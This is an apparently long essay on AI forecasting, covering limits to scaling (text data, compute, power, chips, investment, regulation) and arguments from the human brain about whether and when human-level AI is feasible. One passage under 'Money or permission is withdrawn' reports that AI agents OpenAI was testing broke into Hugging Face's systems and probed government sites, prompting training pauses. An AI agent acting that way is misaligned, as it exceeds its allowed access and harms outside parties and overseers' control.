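The main source of progress in AI has arguably changed once already. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes three news reports, published in quick succession, which claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Until then, most of the industry had expected that making models larger would keep improving them for the foreseeable future. Much of the improvement then came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing.

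It is harder to say whether another engine will follow. Engineers knew the physics of leakage and could calculate when it would matter, but no one has an equivalent theory for language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks their design is wrong and that advanced AI will need "world models" trained on physical data as well as language. He may be right about the eventual limit, but his argument doesn't show how far the present design can go first.

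### An input runs out

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale at a reasonable cost. Production passed the old peak in 2018 and averaged 12.9 million barrels a day in 2023. Hubbert's prediction of a decline held for almost forty years because he was right about the oil that drillers could reach with the methods of his time.

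The best-known forecast of an AI input running out is about human writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as curated sources such as books.

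The revised estimate begins with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, Villalobos and colleagues arrive at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They keep only the 10% to 40% that seems good enough for training, then enlarge the result because developers can use the same text several times. This leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so demand would catch up with supply when

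10 × 2.4^t = 400

which gives t ≈ 4.2 years, or 2028.

Demand is growing so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock of text would change the date only slightly. Twice as much text would last another nine or ten months. The whole web, including pages that search engines can't see, may hold 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the indexed part, but using all of it would add only two years.

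Developers can stretch the supply of text in several ways. The simplest is to repeat it, but *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that this yields little beyond about four passes through the same text. The paper also describes work that extracted much more from a fixed amount of text by both taking strong measures against memorisation and combining the predictions of several models. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead trains a model to write new training text that stays faithful to human originals.

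An experiment in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares repeating text with adding generated text. The researchers trained two models of 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens each, but allowed only 10 billion tokens of original documents. One model trained on the documents four times, while the other trained on them once, with machine-written reasoning added to each. The two improved together at first, then the repeating model levelled off while the other kept improving, most clearly in mathematics.

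That result suggests that a shortage of human text would limit progress less than the count of tokens implies. However, the training set was a thousand times smaller than those of 2024, and part of the gain may come from what the model that wrote the reasoning had already learned from other text. Synthetic text also works best where software can check it, as in mathematics and programming, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress more in subjects where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI.

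Computing power depends on physical inputs, which have been growing even faster than text. The figures in the table below come from the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, except for the last column, which is the number of chips multiplied by Nvidia's specified maximum power per chip (400, 700 and about 1,200 watts). The last row describes a planned site and what it could train.

| Training system | Chips | FLOP/s per chip | Training compute | Power for the chips alone |
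|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 24,000 | 0.3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 megawatts |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, 2024 | 100,000 | 1 × 10^15 | about 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 70 megawatts |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | about 540 megawatts |

The total speed of these systems rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The number of chips grows 2.1-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.7-fold. If buyers stopped increasing the number of chips they order, growth in computing power would slow to 1.7-fold a year, a drop of more than half on a logarithmic scale.

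The power that the chips need rises 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in a single training system would need about 30 gigawatts in 2030, which is the output of some thirty large nuclear reactors and about 6% of average American electricity use. Cooling and other equipment would add to this. The United States could generate that much, but it would have to build the power stations and transmission lines within a few years, so electricity is likely to become a serious constraint around 2029 or 2030 if the trend continues. Spreading a training run over several sites would reduce the power needed at each site but not the total.

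Faster chips are also becoming harder to make. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), shows the interval between chip generations lengthening while AI's demand for computation grows about fourfold a year, roughly twice the growth rate of the chips. An article in the magazine Asterisk, written soon after GPT-4's release, reported that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011. It gave 2029 as the expected limit of photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, and about 2030 as when heat would start switching silicon transistors at random.

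Those dates concern the shrinking of transistors. Manufacturers can still stack circuits in layers or design chips for AI alone. How close any of this comes to the physical limit is a separate question. *The pace of progress 4 years later* finds that recent gains have been small. The 2023 generation from TSMC, the leading manufacturer, raised density by about 35%. The essay also argues that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much further devices could shrink.

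One forecast that slow memory would limit AI training has already failed. Over 20 years, the speed at which memory chips could deliver data had risen 30-fold, while processor speed had risen 90,000-fold. In the most pessimistic scenario in an Asterisk article, training compute could therefore grow only threefold by 2030, and a model on the scale expected of GPT-5 would not be possible until 2040. Yet models trained in 2024 may have used fifteen times as much compute as GPT-4. The scenario projected the speed of a single memory device, but every additional AI chip brings its own memory, so a larger cluster can move more data in total. Fast memory is still expensive. According to the article, the most advanced kind cost $120 per gigabyte, against about $3 for ordinary memory, and heat made it difficult to stack more than 12 layers.

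### Each gain costs more research

Some trends continue only because people work harder and harder to maintain them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied Moore's law as measured by the number of transistors on a chip. It found that by the end of the roughly four decades it covered, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to double about every ten years. The number of transistors grew almost perfectly exponentially, and that curve alone would not have shown how much more effort was needed to sustain it.

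Language models follow a similar pattern when trained with more computation. A model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the actual text. According to Asterisk, OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling found that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about six tenfold increases, or a million times as much computation, since 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5. Steady progress from scaling alone therefore requires spending to grow exponentially. This doesn't show that progress is nearly over, because small reductions in loss can bring large improvements in what a model can do.

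Ben Garfinkel argued in a guest post for AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, that rapid growth in the compute used for AI could equally be a reason to expect very capable systems later rather than sooner. OpenAI had recently reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling every three months, and many readers took this as a sign that such systems would come sooner. But the progress of the preceding years was already known, so if it had taken more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had achieved less. Growth that fast was also less likely to last. Garfinkel observed that people in other fields usually treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. The pharmaceutical industry, for instance, worries that its output of new drugs has stayed level while research spending has grown exponentially.

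He allowed one exception to this conclusion. Faster growth would bring human-level AI closer if somebody could estimate from the brain how much compute it needs, show that this amount would be available before the growth ended, and show that having that compute would be nearly enough. He thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing.

The slowdown Garfinkel forecast has happened. A doubling every three months is 16-fold growth a year, whereas the systems in the table above grew 3.55-fold a year. But he also expected that people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then, and that looks wrong. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in the month of his revision, usually became incoherent after a paragraph. By late 2025 leading models could complete software tasks that take people several hours. His reasoning about returns was sound, but it didn't address how useful the next few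 units of improvement would be.

It also left out the possibility that AI systems take over a growing share of the research. Research effort could then keep rising after companies run out of people to hire. Bloom and colleagues' result would still apply, so the additional effort would have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Money or permission is withdrawn

Funders have twice pulled out of AI on a large scale, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the major results its researchers had promised, and most British universities lost their funding for it. In 1976 the US defence research agency DARPA ended a five-year programme on speech understanding. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had met the programme's main targets that year with a vocabulary of 1,011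 words. The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed within about a year. DARPA cut its AI spending again around the same time.

Measured performance doesn't seem to have flattened in either AI winter, though chess ratings are one of the few measures from the period that allow a comparison over decades. The program Mac Hack played at roughly 1,450 points in 1967, Belle reached 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Thought reached about 2,550 at the end of the 1980s. Ratings rose by around 50 points a year both before and after 1983. In 1977, in the middle of the first winter, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against human players.

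Chess is a favourable case because its programs improved largely by running on faster computers, and customers with no interest in AI paid for those computers. Today, AI companies and their suppliers largely pay for the hardware that drives their progress, so a loss of funding would slow improvements in hardware as well as research.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the planned increase over 2025 at 77%. Another three years of growth at that rate would take the four companies' capital spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of American economic output. Investors might accept spending on that scale if AI were by then doing a large part of the economy's work. Otherwise, spending growth has to slow before the end of the decade, even without a panic among investors.

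A panic among investors could also slow progress. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that an unforeseen technical difficulty could cause a financial crash, because investors expect progress to continue at about its current pace. A modest slowdown could therefore cause a larger one. Deals between AI companies add to the risk. For example, Nvidia has pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn buys Nvidia's chips.

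Bengio himself considers a stall unlikely. The analyst Benedict Evans, also quoted by Landymore, argues that the investment is affordable, since oil and gas companies spend about $600 billion a year. The four technology companies plan to spend more than that in 2026, which weakens the comparison. But Evans is right that AI could earn back much of this money by changing advertising, search and software without reaching human level.

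Permission to train models became a practical constraint in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

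Pauses of this length hardly show up on a long-run trend. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% lower than they would otherwise have been. A six-month pause would leave them lower by a factor of 2.8, but growth could then resume at its old rate, six months behind the original trend. Companies may also recover some of the delay by using the pause for other research.

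A legal limit could stop the trend even while money, chips and ideas were still available. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at an October conference of AI executives, officials and researchers suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. Amodei has called for "some kind of 'speed limit'" on AI systems that research and train their own successors. Governments might, for example, restrict how leading models are used in AI research or how much computing power those models get. But Newton notes that nobody yet has the means to enforce such rules, that no single company or country could impose them, and that the current American government opposes them. A cap is therefore unlikely soon, though another serious accident could change that faster than any of the technical limits could change.

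### How much slower computing growth would matter

Most of these limits would act on AI by slowing the growth of computing power. How much this matters depends on how far recent progress came from computing and how far from better methods. Suppose that each contributed half, and that training compute was growing fivefold a year. Methods must then have been worth another factor of five, so effective compute was growing 5 × 5 = 25-fold a year. If growth in training compute falls to twofold while methods improve as before, effective compute grows 2 × 5 = 10-fold. Since time horizons have grown exponentially, the fair comparison is between logarithms:

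log 10 / log 25 ≈ 0.72

Progress continues at 72% of its earlier pace, and a doubling time of four months becomes about five and a half.

This may be too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. If the contribution of methods slows in proportion, effective compute grows only 2 × 2 = 4-fold a year, and progress falls to 43% of its earlier pace. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over three years in each case, assuming that they double with every fixed multiple of effective compute.

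| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold | 25-fold | 4 months | 512-fold |
| Compute growth falls to twofold, methods unaffected | 10-fold | 5.6 months | about 87-fold |
| Compute stops growing, methods unaffected | 5-fold | 8 months | about 23-fold |
| Compute growth falls to twofold, methods slow equally | 4-fold | 9.3 months | about 15-fold |

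The first and last rows differ enough to make any forecast for 2029 unreliable. Yet even in the last row, the time horizon grows from, say, 16 hours to about 240, which is six weeks of full-time work. Slower growth in computing would slow the growth of the time horizon well before stopping it.

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the philosopher Toby Ord's essays about AI and computing quotes him as expecting "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is that some of the recent growth can happen only once. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

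The best-known case for continued scaling is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It examined power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information around a large cluster, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest limits. Data was a looser limit because Epoch AI also counted images, video and synthetic text.

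These positions are closer than they sound. The Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If training compute grew 3.55-fold a year from there, it would reach Epoch AI's limit in about three years, in 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts the change at about the same time, and a model trained by the standard recipe would use up the supply of human text in 2028. Epoch AI's limit is also an estimate of what would be technically feasible, whereas a slowdown in 2027 would only require a few companies to decide to spend less than they could.

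The dates cluster around 2028 and 2029 partly because growth this fast reaches almost any fixed limit within a few years. Estimates of several of these limits have already risen. But a shortage of either electricity or money would be enough to slow computing growth, even if the other estimates are wrong. Data centres take a year or more to build, so the first sign of a slowdown would probably be a fall in orders for chips and power, well before any change in test scores.

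## What the human brain proves about machine intelligence

Shortages of power, chips or text limit what developers can achieve with today's methods, but they don't settle what is possible, since people acquire general intelligence without a data centre. The existence argument starts from this fact. Many people who make the argument also want it to support a claim about when machines will have general intelligence. That claim needs further premises, most of them much less certain than the existence of brains.

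### Two versions of the argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that natural intelligence should give engineers great confidence that they could build the artificial kind, much as birds and insects had shown that flight was possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote him as an early proponent. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), later set out the reasoning in numbered steps. His evolutionary version runs as follows:

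1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution produced it in this way, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

His other version relies on copying the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
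3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought disasters, bans or a simple lack of interest might prevent human-level AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, relying on estimates of when brain emulation would be feasible. Chalmers suspected that most neuroscientists found such dates overoptimistic. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and nobody had come close.

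The evolutionary version of the argument assumes that engineers will produce intelligence faster than natural selection did, because they can plan. This could be false if evolution needed a lot of luck or an enormously complex history that nobody can repeat.

The emulation version assumes that the brain consists entirely of parts that obey physical laws. A dualist who believes that a non-physical mind steers behaviour would reject this. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. But he attributes this to unusual quantum processes in the brain, and engineers might be able to build those into a machine too.

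Searle and another philosopher, Ned Block, object to the third premise, arguing that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That seems the right definition for forecasting, because a machine that did scientific research as well as people do would transform the economy whether or not it understood anything.

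### Can anyone obtain a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the second premise of the emulation argument without appealing to anything non-physical. They grant that a computer could simulate a brain if it had the right equations and starting conditions, but claim that nobody can ever obtain these. A simulation from basic physics would require the initial quantum state of about 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

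Training a system on human behaviour does not help, in their view, because a system that learns from examples can be guaranteed to perform well only if later situations come from the same statistical distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases need not describe what happens in any single case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble from economics in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

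Landgrebe and Smith ask for more than the existence argument needs. Chalmers requires only approximately human behaviour, and a model of neurons might achieve that as well as a model of particles. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But a person's life is also a single trajectory, and people cope with a changing world using what they have learned from a limited past. Evolution produced brains that can do this without a mathematical model of one. Likewise, AI developers train networks without first writing down equations for the behaviour they want. The difficulty of modelling a brain is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone will emulate one soon, but a much weaker reason to think that no machine could be as intelligent.

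### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Even if human-level AI is possible in principle, finding it might take too long for that to matter in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved this for AI that learns from human data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than some fixed size, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

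Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. The margin ε(n) is small and may shrink as n grows, though not too quickly. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, and the program must do a little better than that. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

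The proof links her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle gives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The goal is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows explosively as the inputs get longer.

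If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than the coin, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, almost certainly none would. These tests would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call existing systems "decoys".

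Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds an error in the step that connects the puzzle to human behaviour. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Some distributions are unlearnable because a cryptographic function has scrambled them, but nobody has shown that this is true of human behaviour.

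Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to photographs from the ImageNet collection and their labels. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level is intractable, when it is trivial.

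The networks that mastered ImageNet had a design that suited natural images, which researchers call an inductive bias. A suitable bias can make a problem easy even if blind search would be hopeless. No one knows whether researchers will find the right bias for general intelligence, but no theorem rules it out.

One way to rescue the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, for instance, and the outputs of some algorithms are impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this would work, because people's working memory is too small for complicated algorithms unless they write down the intermediate steps, and a system given those steps may learn the algorithm much more easily.

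Guerzhoy claims to show only that it remains an open question whether human-like AI is learnable. But two observations make the stronger reading of the theorem hard to believe. Language models continue sentences in humanlike ways far more often than chance, so they seem to meet Dr Ingenia's very low standard for at least one large part of human behaviour. Children also learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, helped by inductive biases they are born with. The theorem describes how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become more complex without limit, so it can't rule out success on situations of the size that people handle. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that human-level AI is inevitable, because the existence argument doesn't show that it is.

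### From "possible" to "possible with these resources"

A brain uses limited amounts of energy, time and experience. That makes a more ambitious argument available, namely that if a brain performs a task with certain resources, those resources are enough for some design. Let c(d) be the amount of computation that a design d needs for the task. Then

min c(d) ≤ c(brain)

where the minimum is over all physically possible designs. The inequality is hard to dispute, but it puts no limit on the cost of whichever design engineers find first.

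Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, argues that the brain's energy use is a poor basis for calculating AI's energy needs, because it proves only that a system that effective exists. Other systems could be far more or far less efficient at the same mental tasks. For example, a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer needs microseconds. The person's neurons are fast enough in principle, but conscious sorting uses them slowly and indirectly. The brain also had to be made of living cells, in a body that builds itself from the inside.

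The argument also requires a common unit for comparing brains and computers. Neurons do not multiply decimal numbers, so any figure for the brain in FLOP is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Erdil's four conditions

Erdil makes the most explicit use of the brain as a bound on resources. For any mental task that people can perform, he argues, the following would be enough to build a neural network that performs it:

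1. 10^15 FLOP/s to run the network
2. 10^24 FLOP to train it
3. a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which some form of evolutionary search could discover with much less than 10^45 FLOP
4. as much training data as a person receives in a lifetime

The human genome limits the algorithm's size, because it had to carry whatever instructions for learning people inherit. Thermodynamics limits the search by restricting how much useful computation could have taken place during the whole of evolution.

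Erdil thinks developers can already meet every condition except the third for most tasks. Leading training runs passed 10^24 FLOP around 2023, and the largest models of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which he estimates is equal to 300 human lifetimes of brain computation. Since AI still fell short of people in many areas when he wrote in March 2025, he infers that its algorithms were worse than the brain's.

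This inference depends on his figure for the brain's computing power. If matching a brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes 10^27 FLOP, and the models of 2024 were trained with only about a third of that. The inference also assumes that the available data are as useful as a person's experience, which includes handling objects and watching how other people respond.

If Erdil's list is right, more chips would not be strictly necessary, which narrows the problem. But AI researchers would still need an algorithm as good as the brain's, and that is most of what they have been looking for.

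### Working out the chance of success by 2030

To turn the conditions into a forecast, Erdil estimates how much computation the search for the algorithm will take. He puts the amount that people had already spent at somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, and expects this cumulative total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He then assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude between the present total and 10^45. The probability of success by 2030 is therefore

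P = log₁₀(growth) / (45 − log₁₀(starting total))

With a starting total of 10^30, this gives 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

| Starting total | Growth by 2030 | Upper limit of search | Probability | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 10^45 FLOP | 20% | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 10^45 FLOP | 16% | 8% |
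| 10^30 FLOP | 100-fold | 10^45 FLOP | 13% | 7% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 10^40 FLOP | 30% | 15% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 10^60 FLOP | 10% | 5% |

The starting total hardly matters, even though Erdil's range for it spans a factor of 10,000, but the shape of the distribution matters much more. If the probability is highest near 10^30 and declines steadily to zero at 10^45, the chance of success within the first three of the fifteen orders of magnitude is 1 − (12/15)², or 36%. If the probability instead rises steadily from zero, the chance is (3/15)², or 4%. If every FLOP, rather than every order of magnitude, is equally likely to be the one that completes the search, the chance is 10^33/10^45, or one in a trillion. Spreading the probability over orders of magnitude is more sensible when nobody knows the scale of a quantity, but no fact about the brain supports that choice.

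Oddly, each failure also raises the model's estimate of the chance that the next step will succeed. If the search has reached 10^33 FLOP by 2030 without success, twelve orders of magnitude remain, and the next thousandfold increase has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of success. No result within the coming decades could therefore count strongly against the model.

It is also doubtful that AI companies' computation counts as a search in the relevant sense, because they use much of it to train and run models of known design and relatively little to try new learning algorithms. However, researchers choose their experiments intelligently, whereas mutations are random. Erdil himself thinks 10% is too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. They can also train a model once and copy it, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

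The comparison with evolution also supports a forecast about the order of progress, which doesn't depend on any estimate of evolution's total search. Natural selection refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but there was little time or selection pressure to refine scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expects AI to catch up with people sooner in science, where the human algorithm is probably poor, than in perception and movement. The gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, four months after he wrote, fit this expectation.

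### Was the evolution of intelligence a fluke?

Erdil's limit of 10^45 FLOP assumes that another search of evolution's size would also succeed. Shulman and Bostrom question this assumption, which they find in every version of the evolutionary argument. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. In either case, everyone who asks how often it develops lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

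How much the effect matters depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is still disputed. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of these people knows this and discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Such a person is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads but has only a 1% chance if it lands tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the effect of the room number, so she should consider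 heads and tails equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, humanity's existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its planet. Under the self-indication assumption, intelligence is up to 10^1000 times as likely to be easy to evolve as hard, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. This would fully restore the evolutionary argument. But under the same assumption, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that infinitely many such observers exist must become certain that they do, so many people will reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

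Even without the self-indication assumption, the details of Earth's history provide some evidence that evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems is not extraordinarily hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches from ours. These cases count as evidence because the selection effect guarantees intelligence only among observers' own ancestors.

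Human intelligence could still have depended partly on luck that these examples don't reveal. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and an octopus brain's methods may not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to get there would probably prevent others from following.

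The timing of human evolution supplies a different kind of evidence. Suppose that intelligence required n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets where intelligence does arise during a habitable period t₀, the share where it has arisen by time t is therefore

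(t/t₀)ⁿ

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with roughly 1.1 billion habitable years to go, so t/t₀ is about 0.8. If intelligence required seven hard steps, 21% of such planets would have developed it as early as Earth did. The share falls to about 1% for 20 steps and two in ten billion for 100. Human evolution therefore probably did not depend on dozens of lucky steps, though the calculation sets no limit on how unlikely each of a few steps could have been. At most one hard step is likely to have fallen within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because that period is such a small part of the Earth's history.

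Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. Their objection doesn't affect most of Erdil's conditions, because the luck involved in producing a brain doesn't change how much computation or data the brain uses. It does affect the upper limit of the search. If evolution typically needs 10^15 Earth-like planets to succeed once, that limit rises from 10^45 to 10^60 FLOP, and Erdil's 20% falls to 10%, as in the last row of the table.

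Even this correction may be too large. Engineers don't need to repeat whatever luck was involved in the origin of life or of complex cells, and they can study existing brains. The objection doesn't apply to the emulation argument, because people can copy a thing without knowing how improbable its origin was.

### Biological anchors

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated what it would cost to repeat evolution on computers. They put the number of living insects at about 10^19. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, which is a deliberately high assumption, insects would have 10^24 neurons between them, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Running it for every neuron over a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, takes

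10^25 × 10^3 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^44 FLOP

This is close to Erdil's limit, though he derived his from thermodynamics. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that running the whole simulation in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on the neuron model. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and another century of growth at the recent rate would barely have reached the bottom of the range. A well-designed search could greatly reduce the computation needed, but they could not tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

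In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used quantities like these, which she called biological anchors, to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her lowest anchor was the computation in one human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP, and her highest was the computation in all of evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to intermediate estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain, assuming it learned as inefficiently as the networks of the time. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when each amount would become affordable. Overall, she gave even odds that developers could afford to train transformative AI by about 2050.

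The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if training compute kept growing 3.55-fold a year, getting from one to the other would take 31 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much weight each anchor receives.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the use of the brain to forecast AI. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no guide to the other. The computation AI needs also depends on what researchers know, and it drops whenever they find a better method. He gave the example of Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and expected machines to match it by around 2010. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate on time, but human-level AI had not been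 developed by then.

Yudkowsky's objection is correct against anyone who treats an anchor as the amount of computation AI will require. It follows from the same inequality as Sandberg's point, because a brain shows how much is enough for the best design, not how much the next design will need. The lifetime anchor has already failed as a prediction for existing methods, since GPT-4 used about 20 times that amount. But Cotra used a range of anchors to acknowledge this uncertainty, and a high anchor can still serve as a rough upper limit if evolution's success was not a fluke.

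The objection does not favour later dates either. Yudkowsky thought that a discovery could bring powerful AI well before 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Her main reasons were what AI systems had done in the meantime and a new view of which abilities would be transformative, not more accurate measurements of the brain.

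## How brains and machines compare in energy and computation

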